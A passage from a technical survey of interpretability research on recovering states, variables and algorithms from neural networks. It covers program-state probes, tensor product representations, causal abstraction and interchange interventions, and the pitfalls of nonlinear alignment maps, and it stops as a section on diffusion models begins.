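To see whether the model represented the missing states, Jin and Rinard recorded its vector after each operation it wrote. They also ran the unfinished program to find out where the robot was at that point. They then used probes to predict three features from the vector: the robot's position relative to its start, the direction it faced, and whether an obstacle was directly ahead.

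These features are an abstraction of the full grid, and Jin and Rinard point out that following them through a program amounts to an abstract interpretation of that program. For example, suppose the robot is at (0, 0), facing east, with nothing in its way. After "move", it is at (1, 0) and still facing east. The three features do not determine whether an obstacle is now directly ahead, so a sound abstract step must allow for both possibilities. The probe, however, has to give the correct answer for a particular run.

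For the first half of training, the model's programs were repetitive and only about 10% were correct. At one point it wrote nine "pick up a marker" operations regardless of the grids. Its programs then became more varied, and the share that were correct rose from 25% to over 90% in the last quarter of training. In the second half, the probes' accuracy rose nearly in step with the share of correct programs (R² between 0.82 and 0.90). The table gives the probes' final accuracy, in per cent, for current and future program states.

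| Probe | Current state | One operation ahead | Two operations ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 61.1 | 60.1 |
| 1-layer nonlinear | 79.1 | 75.1 | 72.5 |
| 2-layer nonlinear | 82.3 | 79.2 | 77.3 |
| Assuming that nothing changes | 100 | 83.9 | 75.6 |

Each score is a geometric mean over the three features, so it overstates how often a probe gets all three right. If errors on the features were independent, the best probe, which scored 0.823, would get all three right only about 56% of the time (0.823³).

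Jin and Rinard also conclude that the model represents what it is about to write, but the evidence for this is weaker. Only one of the six predictions about future states beat a baseline that assumes the state doesn't change. That baseline is strict, though, because it starts from the true current state, which the probe has to estimate.

### Whether the probe learned the semantics

A nonlinear probe could also succeed if the model's vector contained only the starting grids and a list of the operations so far. By training on thousands of correct states, the probe could learn what the operations do and work out the robot's position itself. The semantics would then be in the probe, and the model would have only a record of the text.

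Jin and Rinard tested this by changing what the operations mean. They kept the model's vectors, reran the same programs under the new meanings, and trained new probes to predict the resulting states. A probe should learn the new meanings as easily as the old ones if the vectors only record the program's text, but it should predict the new states less accurately if the vectors contain the robot's actual state.

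One version swapped left and right. The other reassigned all five operations so that, for instance, "turn right" moved the robot forward and "move" turned it left. These are the probes' scores for the current state, in per cent.

| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | All five reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| 1-layer nonlinear | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
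| 2-layer nonlinear | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

The scores drop in every case, which counts against the idea that the vectors hold only a record. But the larger drops in the last column are not a fair measure, because the state changes more often after the reassignment and would be harder to work out from any record. In the original language, picking up or putting down a marker changes none of the three features, whereas after the reassignment four of the five operations turn the robot and the fifth moves it.

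Swapping left and right avoids this problem because the new language is a mirror image of the old one and equally difficult. Here the drop is only 1.7 to 5.9 points. One would expect a small drop even if the model represents the robot's state, since a probe can find the new position by reflecting the old one (unless an obstacle interferes). The gap was also absent early in training, when the model kept writing the same few programs, and it grew as the model improved. The model's vectors therefore probably contain some information about the program's real state, but it is hard to say how much of the 82% comes from the model and how much from the probe.

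### Larger code models

Results from programs with several variables are less encouraging. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) examined a Transformer trained on short programs that set variables to digits or to other variables. It used linear probes to read the whole program state after each line, meaning the value of every variable from a to z. Probes on the best layer recovered the correct value for 30.87% of assigned variables and the correct complete state for 8.90% of lines. The model still solved its task well, and copying internal vectors from one run into another showed that the model passed along only the assignments relevant to the final question.

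This is efficient for answering one question but awkward for verification, because checking a specification about y requires the value of y even if the model was asked about x. The probes also tested for the whole state in a single vector, whereas the model seems to store each assignment where it occurs in the text and retrieve it when needed.

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) repeated the search on real Python code with four much more capable models, which gave the right answer 70–75% of the time. It tested whether a probe could read a variable's final value. On three of the models, the probe did 2.8 to 3.7 times as well as guessing from the full vocabulary of values. But a program's text usually contains only a few candidate values, and guessing among those would be right about 31% of the time. The probe did 0.9 to 1.2 times as well as this stricter baseline,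 and the difference was not distinguishable from zero for any of the four models.

A causal test on the same code was also inconclusive. Giving the model the value that the probe had decoded improved its output, but so did giving it a wrong value. In all 18 runs on synthetic data, a wrong value had made the output worse, as expected. The study concludes that, for computed values, the probe cannot distinguish what the model represents from what is already in the prompt. In Karel, the model at least had no intermediate states in its text to copy.

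Models can predict program states when they write them out. *What I cannot execute, I do not understand* (2025) trained models on execution traces, which list the line that runs next and the values of the variables at each step. They predicted the next line with 99.5% accuracy, and with 95.1% when they had to skip several lines at once. Variable values became much harder to predict over several steps. According to *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026), the 32-billion-parameter Code World Model has since been trained on traces from over 120 million functions. A written trace has a practical advantage over a probe because a tool can compare it with a real run of the program. But it does not show whether the model's vectors hold the same state when the model writes nothing down.

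### Binding roles to fillers with tensor products

Part of the difficulty may be that researchers look for values without a theory of how a vector could assign them to variables. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed such a theory, tensor product representations, in 1990. Each filler (such as a value) has a vector f, and each role (such as a variable) has a vector r. The tensor product f ⊗ r binds them by multiplying every number in f by every number in r, which gives a grid of numbers. The sum of the grids for all the filler-role pairs in a structure represents the whole structure.

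Take the two-item list "car, bicycle", with these vectors:

- car = (2, 1) and bicycle = (0, 3)
- first = (1, 1) and second = (1, −1)

Binding "car" to the first place gives a grid with the rows (2, 2) and (1, 1). Binding "bicycle" to the second place gives the rows (0, 0) and (3, −3). The list is their sum:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| "car, bicycle" | 2 | 2 |
| | 4 | −2 |

The list "bicycle, car" has the rows (2, −2) and (4, 2), so the two orders have different representations. Adding the vectors for "car" and "bicycle" would give (2, 4) for either order.

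The fillers can also be recovered. To find what is in first place, we take the dot product of each row with (1, 1), which gives (4, 2), and divide by 2, the dot product of (1, 1) with itself. This gives (2, 1), the vector for "car". The same procedure with (1, −1) gives (0, 3), the vector for "bicycle". Exact recovery is possible whenever no role vector is a weighted sum of the others, but roles that are not perpendicular need a slightly different calculation. If the roles were "hitter" and "hit" instead of "first" and "second", the same grids would distinguish the two accidents.

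A network's vectors will not look like tidy grids. The general form therefore allows the sum to be stretched, rotated and shifted:

h ≈ W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

where W is a fixed matrix and b a fixed vector. Smolensky suggested this as a way to design networks. Whether ordinary networks arrive at it through training is an empirical question.

### Replacing a network's vectors with an equation

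To test this, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, chose a set of roles and fitted the filler vectors, role vectors, W and b so that the equation reproduced a network's representations as closely as possible. They then replaced the network's own vectors with the equation's output. If the network still gives the right answers, the equation has captured what the network needs to produce them.

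They began with small networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of up to six letters. The best role was a letter's position counted from both ends, so that Q in "Q M Z" is first from the left and third from the right. Across four types of network and three tasks, the average share of lists that came out entirely correct was at least 97.3%, and above 99% in all but one case. The equation did badly when every letter had the same role, which amounts to adding the letters while ignoring their order. Reasonable roles could also fail, as counting from the left did for networks that reversed lists.

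The main test used GPT-OSS, an open-weight OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters, on arithmetic, syllogisms, short Python programs and three ways of rewriting English sentences. At every layer, McCoy and colleagues replaced the vectors for the variable parts of the input. The best roles depended on the task. In the Python task, for example, one role was "second letter in the list that is the value of x", and each token's vector contained pairs for the earlier tokens as well as its own. With the best roles for each task, the model's accuracy fell by at most 2.36 percentage points on any of the six tasks.

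The equation can also be used to edit one part of a structure. To change the second item of the list above from "bicycle" to "car", one subtracts bicycle ⊗ second and adds car ⊗ second. McCoy and colleagues made such edits to the vectors of GPT-OSS itself. In −2 + 3 × −4, for example, they replaced the 3 with an 8, which should change the answer from −14 to −34. Edits of this kind worked 97.8% of the time. Changing which variable a Python program passes to a function worked 96% of the time, and moving a letter from one variable's list to another's worked 95% of the time. The average success rate over 31 types of edit was 90.3%.

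The same results could occur if the model had a separate, unrelated vector for every combination, such as "car in second place". McCoy and colleagues therefore fitted the equation without some of the combinations, then tested it on those. If the model had no systematic way to combine fillers and roles, the best strategy for three unseen combinations would be to assign the three leftover items to the three empty places at random, which succeeds one time in six. The equation did substantially better than this in nearly every case, though arithmetic in GPT-OSS was an exception.

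For variables and roles, this is the strongest evidence so far. It has three limitations that matter for formal use.

First, the researchers supplied the roles by writing a parser for each task that decided which token was "the second letter in x". The method can therefore confirm a proposed structure but not discover one. It can also confirm more structure than the model has. If a network counted positions only from the left, roles that count from both ends would fit it just as well.

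Second, the equation describes the input but not the model's computation. Each token contributes its own terms to the sum, but no term represents an intermediate result such as 3 × −4, which the model has to compute as it produces its answer. In terms of transition systems, the equation gives the initial state, with its variables and their values, but no later states or transitions.

The third limitation is that a property verified for the equation could fail for the model, because the equation produces cleaner vectors than the model does. McCoy and colleagues also examined the vectors that seven language models compute for the full stop at the end of a sentence, and trained a separate network to reconstruct the sentence from that vector. For complex sentences and the middle layer of GPT-OSS, this network was right 71% of the time with the model's real vectors and 96% of the time with the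 equation's. They conclude that the real vectors have the same structure as the equation's, but with noise that the equation removes.

### Attention heads that replace tokens with variables

A formal rule has to apply to anything of the right form. If a program swaps x and y, it does so for any two values. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, examined how Llama 3 70B, a Meta language model, handles a rule of this kind. Each prompt gives two examples of a pattern and asks for the end of a third:

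cup, road, cup; sky, pen, sky; hat, leaf, …

The answer is "hat" because the pattern is ABA. Other prompts use the pattern ABB. The words are random, so the model cannot rely on associations between them, but it was still right 95% of the time.

Attention in a Transformer is divided among many heads, each of which copies a particular kind of information from earlier tokens. Yang and colleagues propose that the model solves the task with three groups of heads:

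1. In early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" compare the tokens within each example. At the second "cup", they find the match with the first "cup" and record the position of the match, which identifies the token as an A.
2. In middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" work at the end of the prompt. They use the pattern of the earlier examples to predict that the next item is also an A.
3. In late layers, "retrieval heads" find the token that plays the part of A in the last example, which is "hat".

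The third stage resembles what a computer does when it looks up the value of a variable.

To separate variables from tokens, Yang and colleagues compared prompts like the one above with prompts whose examples read "road, cup, cup". The word "cup" comes last in both, but it is an A in the first and a B in the second. They ran the model on the second kind of prompt, recorded the output of a head, and inserted it while the model processed the first kind. The answer should shift from "hat" to "leaf" if the head carries the variable, and stay the same if it carries only the token "cup". A small number of heads in early and middle layers shifted the answer in this way. Switching off the heads with the strongest effects quickly brought the probability of the right answer to zero, whereas the researchers had to switch off almost all the heads with the weakest effects to get the same result.

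The variables are imperfect, because the outputs of the first two groups of heads were more similar not only when they stood for the same variable but also, to a lesser extent, when they came from the same token. Yang and colleagues accept that the model only approximates the scheme, and suggest that this leakage of token identity might explain why language models reason better about some subjects than others. Renaming a variable or changing irrelevant values cannot affect whether a rule applies in a program, but it might in this model.

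### Relations that keep their vector and relations that do not

The symbolic induction heads were largely the same heads that produce function vectors (the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.82). A function vector summarises the task in a prompt's examples, such as "give the opposite". Adding it while the model processes a different prompt can make the model do that task, so the vector may be a reusable operation.

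*Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025) tested whether these vectors stay the same when only the presentation changes, using the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models. The vectors for "antonym" were similar in English and French. In multiple-choice format, however, they were closer to the vectors for other multiple-choice tasks than to those for "antonym" in ordinary format. A function vector therefore mixes the relation with details such as whether the answer is a word or a letter.

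They then searched for attention heads whose outputs depended mainly on the relation. For each head, they checked whether prompts about the same relation gave more similar outputs than prompts about different relations, and scored the match on a scale where 0 means no relationship. The best head scored 0.75 for relations such as "antonym" and "category" (table → furniture). They added the outputs of the three best heads to get what they call a concept vector. Its average similarity was 0.8 between languages and 0.7 between ordinary and multiple-choice formats.

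The concept vector sometimes represented the right relation even when the model gave a wrong answer. In prompts that mixed antonyms with translations, adding the concept vector for "antonym" made the model more likely to produce antonyms, and a vector from French prompts worked as well as one from English prompts. A vector from multiple-choice prompts had almost no effect, so a similarity of 0.7 was apparently too low for the vectors to be interchangeable.

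They found no such heads for "previous" and "next". The tasks included familiar lists (Monday → Tuesday) and arbitrary rows of symbols, where the model had to pick out the letter before or after a star. No head scored above 0.16. The vectors grouped by the type of list or by whether the prompt contained words or letters. Yet the larger model was right 98% of the time on familiar lists and 62% of the time on the rows of symbols, so it was somehow doing these tasks without one common representation.

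Opiełka and colleagues connect this to a failure to generalise. In letter-string puzzles, if "abc" becomes "abd", then "ghi" should become "ghj". The prompt can also define a new alphabet with some letters in different places. The 70B model solved 35% of the puzzles with the normal alphabet, 10% when 2 letters had moved, and none when 10 or more had. That model is from 2024, and newer ones may well do better. These models may also represent "next" nonlinearly, which the method would miss.

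A transition system needs "next" more than the other three relations. A checker can itself supply the order of states in time, just as it handles "always". But a specification may also contain phrases like "the next car in the queue" or "the previous value of x", and a reading of "next" that differs between weekdays, letters and queues is not a single predicate.

### Operations and conditions in ConceptARC tasks

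Opiełka and colleagues looked at simple relations between words. More recently, in *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) studied what models represent when they have to infer a whole transformation. In ARC puzzles, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ConceptARC is a set of these puzzles organised by concept, such as "inside and outside" or "count". Mondorf and colleagues built a generator for new puzzles of this type and used it to make 100 for each of 16 concepts.

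Each puzzle is a small program with three parts. The layout specifies what is in the grid, the selector picks out the objects the rule applies to, and the action is what happens to them. For example, in "recolour everything inside the rectangle", the selector is "inside the rectangle" and the action is "recolour". The selector and action resemble the preconditions and effects in Geffner's description of "pick".

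Mondorf and colleagues recorded a model's vector after the model had read three examples of a puzzle. They measured how often two puzzles with a common property had more similar vectors than two puzzles without it. A score of 50% is chance. The scores below are from the middle layers of Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba.

| Common property | Score |
|---|---|
| Action | 73.4% |
| Concept | 64.5% |
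| Layout | 62.5% |
| Selector | 57.7% |

The vectors thus reflect what a rule does much more than which objects it applies to. Puzzles with the same action may look alike, but the score for actions was still 71.6% when the researchers compared only puzzles with visually similar grids. Visual features alone scored about 60%.

The same model solved 63.48% of the test grids, the best result among the open-weight models in the study. Each puzzle had ten test grids, and the model solved at least one of them in 93.21% of puzzles but all ten in only 23.17%. The 23.17% is the relevant figure for a formal rule, because a rule that gives the wrong result for some inputs is a different rule. The model did worst on "count", "same or different" and "order", which require comparing objects. Its difficulty with "order" fits the absence of a stable "next", though the two studies used different models and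 very different tasks.

Clearer internal structure did not come with better performance. Mondorf and colleagues also trained a small network from scratch, which learned one vector for each puzzle. These vectors were organised by action even more strongly than Qwen's, scoring 86.2%, but the network solved all ten grids in only 2% of puzzles. With 24 training examples per puzzle instead of 3, that rose to 58.3%. The comparison with Qwen is loose, because Qwen had to infer each rule from the prompt. Still, a vector can evidently identify the type of operation without specifying the exact rule. As Mondorf and colleagues acknowledge, the evidence is also correlational, because they did not alter the vectors to see whether the model's answers would change.

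### States, labels and steps

Labels are the easiest part of a transition system to read out. In Karel, for example, a probe can estimate the label "an obstacle is ahead" from the model's vector. States have been read out in two more limited forms. Jin and Rinard read a simplified state that changed as the program went on, but only in a 350-million-parameter model with one robot and five operations. McCoy and colleagues recovered variables together with their values from a model nearly 60 times as large, but only as the input stated them. Nobody has yet reliably read computed values for several variables at once from a large model running ordinary code. The one direct attempt on Python did no better than guessing among the values in the prompt.

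The evidence is least developed for steps. The closest evidence from larger models concerns reasoning, where a step leads from premises to a conclusion. In *LLMs Think with DAGs*, Zhong, He and colleagues (2026) gave models logic problems with known proofs and trained linear probes to predict which statements follow directly from which others and how far along in the proof each statement is. The probes did much better than controls that used only the words of the statements, and they improved with model size in the Qwen3 family, up to 14 billion parameters.

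Zhong and colleagues also adjusted the vectors of a 4-billion-parameter model while it was reasoning, to move the probes' readings closer to the correct proof. On problems the model originally got wrong, correct answers rose from 47 to 73 out of 363 attempts. However, they computed the adjustments from the correct proof, so the adjustments may have given the model some information about the answer. In addition, a probe that detects a link between two statements does not identify the rule used to derive one from the other.

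A direct test of a step, following the condition for abstract interpretation, would apply the operation's known rule to the state read from the model's vector and compare the result with the state read after the model has processed the operation. Jin and Rinard's scores do not provide this test, because they compare each reading with the robot's true state separately. Two consecutive readings can both be wrong but still consistent with the operation's rule, or one can be right and the next wrong. A probe that reads each state correctly 82% of the time, with independent errors, gets all the states of a ten-operation program right only about 14% of the time.

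## Whether the model uses the structure that is found

A probe could read every program state correctly even if the model did not compute with those states. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a thought experiment that adds one neuron to a middle layer of a language model. The neuron's value is −1 if the subject of the sentence is masculine and +1 if it is feminine, and no later layer receives anything from it. A probe can read gender perfectly from that layer, but changing the neuron never changes the model's output.

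An abstraction built on a neuron that the model doesn't use can't reliably predict what the model does. Suppose a car's network has a neuron that detects pedestrians, but the network brakes in response to the stripes of a crossing. As long as pedestrians appear only at crossings, the rule "if the neuron is on, the car stops" fits every observation. The rule fails when someone crosses elsewhere, because the neuron correctly turns on but the car doesn't stop. A proof could rely on the correlation if it held for every possible input, but observing a sample of inputs can't establish that.

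*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives three conditions for a part of a system to represent a property. The part must carry information about the property, the system must use that information in its task, and it must be possible for the part to be wrong. Probes test only the first condition. Jin and Rinard also tested only the first when they reassigned meanings, because they did not change the model's vectors. McCoy and colleagues tested the second with their edits to GPT-OSS.

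### An interchange intervention, step by step

A network might receive four whole numbers a, b, c and d, and have to answer "yes" if a = b and c = d are both true or both false. An obvious algorithm computes the truth value of each equality, then checks whether the two values agree.

The network below is adapted from one that Geiger, Harding and Icard built by hand for inputs of 0 and 1. Its first layer computes four numbers:

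max(0, a − b), max(0, b − a), max(0, c − d), max(0, d − c)

The first two add up to p, the difference between a and b, and the last two add up to q, the difference between c and d. Later layers compute |p − q| − 0.99(p + q), and the network outputs "yes" if the result is zero or less.

The hypothesis is that the first two numbers in the layer hold the variable "left equal". To test it with an interchange intervention, a researcher runs the network on a base input and a source input, copies those two numbers from the source run into the base run, and lets the base run continue. The researcher makes the same change in the algorithm by giving "left equal" its value for the source input.

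| | Input | First layer | Left equal | Right equal | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5, 5, 3, 7 | 0, 0, 0, 4 | true | false | no |
| Source | 2, 9, 6, 6 | 0, 7, 0, 0 | false | true | no |
| Base after the swap | 5, 5, 3, 7 | 0, 7, 0, 4 | false | false | yes |

After the swap, the algorithm compares "false" with "false" and outputs "yes". The network also outputs "yes", even though its input still contains two fives, so its output must have come from the copied numbers.

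A wrong hypothesis can fail this test. If the researcher had assumed that the first number alone holds "left equal", the swap would have replaced a 0 with a 0. The network would still have output "no", while the algorithm would have output "yes".

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines interchange intervention accuracy as the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. If the source input is always the same as the base input, the interventions change nothing and the measure is ordinary accuracy.

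### Causal abstraction and soundness

Causal abstraction is the relation that these interventions test. Let L be the network and H the algorithm. One map, τ, translates a state of the network into values of the algorithm's variables, as when (0, 7) becomes "left equal is false". Another, ω, translates each intervention i on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. H is a causal abstraction of L if

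τ(run L with i) = run H with ω(i)

for every intervention i that ω covers. Running the network and then translating gives the same result as translating and then running the algorithm.

The soundness condition of formal methods, α(f(γ(a))) ⊑ f♯(a), also compares taking a real step and then abstracting with taking the abstract step directly. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues describe abstract interpretation as a special case of causal abstraction, with τ in place of α. But soundness allows the abstract step to be broader than necessary, whereas causal abstraction requires the two results to be equal. Zhang (2024), in *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability*, therefore describes causal abstraction as centred more on equivalence than on abstraction.

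The usual practice of causal abstraction is far weaker in another respect, because soundness must hold for all states, whereas researchers usually measure interchange intervention accuracy on a sample. They can test every combination in very small cases. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues checked a handmade network with 81 possible inputs, including all 531,441 ways of choosing a base and two sources. For larger networks, they define an approximate version of causal abstraction that can average the agreement over a distribution of interventions. They also mention an earlier version that uses the largest disagreement instead of an average, which is closer to what a proof needs.

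The four-number network shows that rare errors may not show up in average accuracy. If both pairs are unequal, the network answers wrongly whenever one difference is more than 199 times the other. A few lines of algebra prove that this never happens with whole numbers from 0 to 199, so the abstraction is exact on that range. If the range also includes 200, the network fails on inputs such as 0, 200, 0, 1. Only about one random intervention in a million would reveal the error, so a test of 10,000 interventions would have a 99% chance of finding no errors.

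### Any algorithm in any network

Trained networks seldom store a variable in its own small set of neurons, so researchers use an invertible map φ, called an alignment map, to rewrite a layer's vector in new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates between the two runs, then apply φ⁻¹ to return to the original coordinates. Distributed alignment search trains φ so that the network's answers after each swap match the algorithm's. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that, in networks trained on the equal-pairs task, no set of neurons matched the two-step algorithm, but a rotation of the layer did.

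Training φ on the desired answers creates a risk that φ itself will do the algorithm's work. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this risk has no limit if φ can be any invertible function. Any algorithm is then a causal abstraction of any network, at least for interchange interventions, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
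- Different inputs have different vectors at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some vector that produces it.
- The algorithm's variables can be matched to parts of the network in an order that fits its layers.
- The network solves the task.

Such a map can exist because a swap combines some coordinates from the base with others from the source, and usually no real input has that combination. φ⁻¹ can therefore send the combination to an unused vector that produces the answer the algorithm requires, without changing anything else. The fifth assumption covers the case where the base and source are the same. The swap then changes nothing, so the network's own answer must already be right.

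These assumptions are plausible. Sutter, Minder and colleagues show that, ignoring rounding, the second holds almost surely for transformers with random weights. The third can fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce all their possible outputs. The fifth matters most for a verifier. A proof about the algorithm would carry over to the network's ordinary answers only because the theorem assumes that those answers are correct.

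The theorem guarantees only that a map exists, so Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested whether training could find one. They used a version of the equal-pairs task and a network with three layers of 16 neurons. With linear maps, accuracy for the two-step algorithm fell sharply in the third layer, which would suggest the variables were no longer easily accessible there. With a nonlinear map, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so the apparent location of the variables depended on the choice of map.

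They then applied the method to untrained networks with random weights. The most complex map reached over 80% interchange intervention accuracy in the best of five runs, where guessing would give about 50%. These networks could not do the task, so they did not meet the fifth assumption. The vectors still contained the input, and the map itself had evidently learned much of the task.

The result was more extreme with language models. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records the order of the names. In the Pythia family, only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task, but nonlinear maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with randomly initialised models of every size, down to 31 million parameters.

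The experiments do not show that training can fit every algorithm. One candidate for the equal-pairs task copied the first item and did everything else in its last step. It stayed near 50% with all the maps, although the network's vectors seemed to contain that item. Sutter, Minder and colleagues attribute this failure to a map that was too small.

The non-linear representation dilemma is the choice between a linear map, which may miss variables that the network stores nonlinearly, and an unrestricted map, which can find variables that the network does not use.

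### Restricting the map to linear ones

The simplest reply is to allow only linear maps, and the experiments give it some support. For the largest Pythia model, accuracy with linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task. But it was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a linear map may itself learn part of the task.

Allowing only linear maps also assumes that the model represents the structure linearly, which is part of the question under study. Some small recurrent networks store a sequence by giving each symbol a direction and each position a different magnitude, and a linear map cannot separate the positions. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model, but researchers who search only with linear maps are unlikely to find one.

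Linear maps can also create variables. Suppose a model's vectors have two coordinates (g, n), where g is −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one. The model's verb depends only on n and is plural if n > 0. All the subjects in the test are singular, so "the man" is (−1, −1) and "the woman" is (1, −1).

Under the linear map φ(g, n) = (g, n − g), "the man" becomes (−1, 0) and "the woman" becomes (1, −2). Copying the first coordinate from "the woman" to "the man" gives (1, 0). The inverse map, φ⁻¹(u, v) = (u, u + v), takes this to (1, 1) in the original space, and the model now writes "the man … are". Gender appears to control the verb only because the map combines number and gender in its second coordinate.

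Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this a parasite feature. It joins a direction that separates the inputs to an unrelated direction that steers the output. They prove that an invertible linear map can join the two whenever the inputs are separated cleanly enough, and that a similar result holds for rotations under stricter conditions. They also trained such a map on Pythia 1B, and gender strongly affected the verb after the swap. Ordinary outputs would reveal this case, because the model does not write "the woman are" without intervention.

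Their second case is harder to detect because the model does solve the task. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and researchers had suggested that it uses a variable for carrying the one. If it does, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find this variable, but the interventions worked well when Sutter, Yao and colleagues followed a rotation with a linear map on just two coordinates.

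Two further tests suggest that this was also a parasite. Within the two coordinates, sums with and without a carry differed along one direction, but the answer rose or fell by 10 along a perpendicular direction. By contrast, for a genuine feature, such as whether the subject is singular or plural in "the key is", the inputs already lay in the regions that produced their matching verbs. In the second test, removing the two coordinates from Llama lowered its accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence, although models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

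### New inputs and simpler maps

A second reply is that a real alignment should work on inputs that were not used to train φ. Sutter, Minder and colleagues exposed one of the false alignments this way, when the nonlinear map had low accuracy on sentences with entirely new names. But the maps that succeeded on random networks had also passed a test on unseen examples of the usual kind, so new examples are a useful check only if they differ from the training examples in a relevant way.

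Testing for generalisation is less effective at ruling out parasite features, which passed tests on held-out sentences and sums. In the two-coordinate example, the false connection works for any new sentence whose subject has a clear gender, because the map relies on directions that are present in all such sentences.

The third reply is to penalize an alignment for needing a complex map. For the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, a map with eight layers was nearly perfect at every stage of training, while maps with one or two layers became perfect only later. We can therefore learn something about the model from how complex the map must be, even when its accuracy is uninformative. However, researchers have not agreed on how to trade accuracy against complexity. They never settled the same problem for probes, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues advise deciding case by case.

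### Compositional interpretability

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, propose a more systematic way to count complexity. They treat a model as a diagram of parts, together with the function that each part computes. An explanation can label a part directly, or it can label the function that the part computes. Their first requirement is that both routes give the same label:

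I_S = I_C ∘ ⟦·⟧

Here ⟦·⟧ maps a part to its function, I_C labels functions, and I_S labels parts. If I_S labels a part "left equal", I_C must therefore give that part's function the same label.

Labels can be consistent but uninformative. For example, "a mathematical function" is true of every part. The second requirement is that one can rebuild each part's function from its label, to within a tolerance ε. This is stricter than requiring answers to match after a swap. A label such as "gender sets the verb" should fail because the function rebuilt from it would use gender, which the model's own function does not use.

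Among the explanations that meet both requirements, Gauderis and colleagues prefer the shortest. The length is the number of bits needed to describe the parts and their connections, plus the number needed to relate the parts to human concepts. Suppose these are 1,000 and 100 bits. A new decomposition that reduces the first to 600 and raises the second to 300 is better, because the total falls from 1,100 to 900. If the second rose to 600, the total would be 1,200 and the new decomposition would be worse. A nonlinear map that does the network's computation would presumably take many bits to describe, so it could no longer make an algorithm fit without lengthening the explanation.

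The weakness is in the second term because, as Gauderis and colleagues accept, the amount of explanation needed to relate a part to human concepts depends on who is interpreting it. Their guarantee that a more compact decomposition gives a shorter explanation holds if the chosen code already favours parts that people find easy to interpret. Two researchers with different codes could therefore disagree about whether a network contains "left equal". Unlike an accuracy figure alone, their account makes the choice of code explicit.

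Approximation is another obstacle to proof. Gauderis and colleagues let the user choose the inputs on which a rebuilt part must be accurate. A verifier would need each rebuilt part's error to stay within the tolerance on every input the specification covers, and would also need a bound on how errors grow from one part to the next.

### What a claim of recovery has to state

Geiger, Harding and Icard define implementation relative to a class of allowed maps, so the claim that a network contains an algorithm is incomplete unless it names the class. Even then, there may be several alignments between the same network and algorithm, according to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026). A claim to have recovered an abstraction should therefore specify the algorithm, the layer, the class of maps and the inputs.

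Intervention accuracy needs a control, as probe accuracy does. The most direct control is to fit the same class of maps to the same network with random weights and count only the difference between the two scores. The researcher should also remove the supposed variable to see whether performance falls, and check that the representations of ordinary inputs already lie where the variable's values would put them. The carry variable in Llama succeeded under intervention but failed both the removal test and the check on ordinary inputs.

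Passing all of these tests would justify saying that the model probably uses the variable on similar inputs. If 10,000 randomly chosen interventions all succeed, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.03%, but only if future cases come from the same distribution. A specification usually applies regardless of the distribution.

Exact agreement can also require a different algorithm from the one people had in mind. For the four-number network with inputs up to 200, the simple algorithm is wrong in about one in a million cases, and an exact one needs an exception for pairs whose differences are very unequal. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that the simple algorithm may still explain more, because it lets us call the deviation an error. A verifier also needs either the exception or an abstract step broad enough to include it. We can find the exception in a four-number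 network by simple algebra on its weights, but interchange interventions on a large model find only the exceptions that happen to be in the sample.

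## Concepts in diffusion models

A prompt such as "a red cube left of a blue sphere" makes a precise claim about an image: there are objects x and y such that

red(x) ∧ cube(x) ∧ blue(y) ∧ sphere(y) ∧ left(x, y)

Each of the first four parts is a predicate of one object, and "left" is a relation between two. The variables matter too, because "a blue cube right of a red sphere" has the same colours and shapes.

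In a text-to-image diffusion model, the text encoder turns the prompt into one vector per token. The denoising network represents the noisy image as a grid of positions, each with its own vector. At every denoising step, cross-attention copies information from the text to the image. It computes a score q·k for each pair of image position and token, where q comes from the position and k from the token, and each position receives the most information from the tokens with the highest scores. Predicates and relations could be represented in the token vectors, the position vectors, or the attention scores.

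| Place | Possible predicate | Possible relation |
|---|---|---|
| Text vectors | A direction for "red" in the vector of "cube" | A direction for "left of" in the vector of "sphere" |
| Cross-attention | A head through which image positions read "cube" | A head that scores "left" higher towards the left edge |
| Image vectors | A feature active where the image will be red | A comparison of where "cube" and "sphere" are active |
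| Finished image | A detector's verdict | A comparison of the objects' coordinates |

### Putting two objects in the right places

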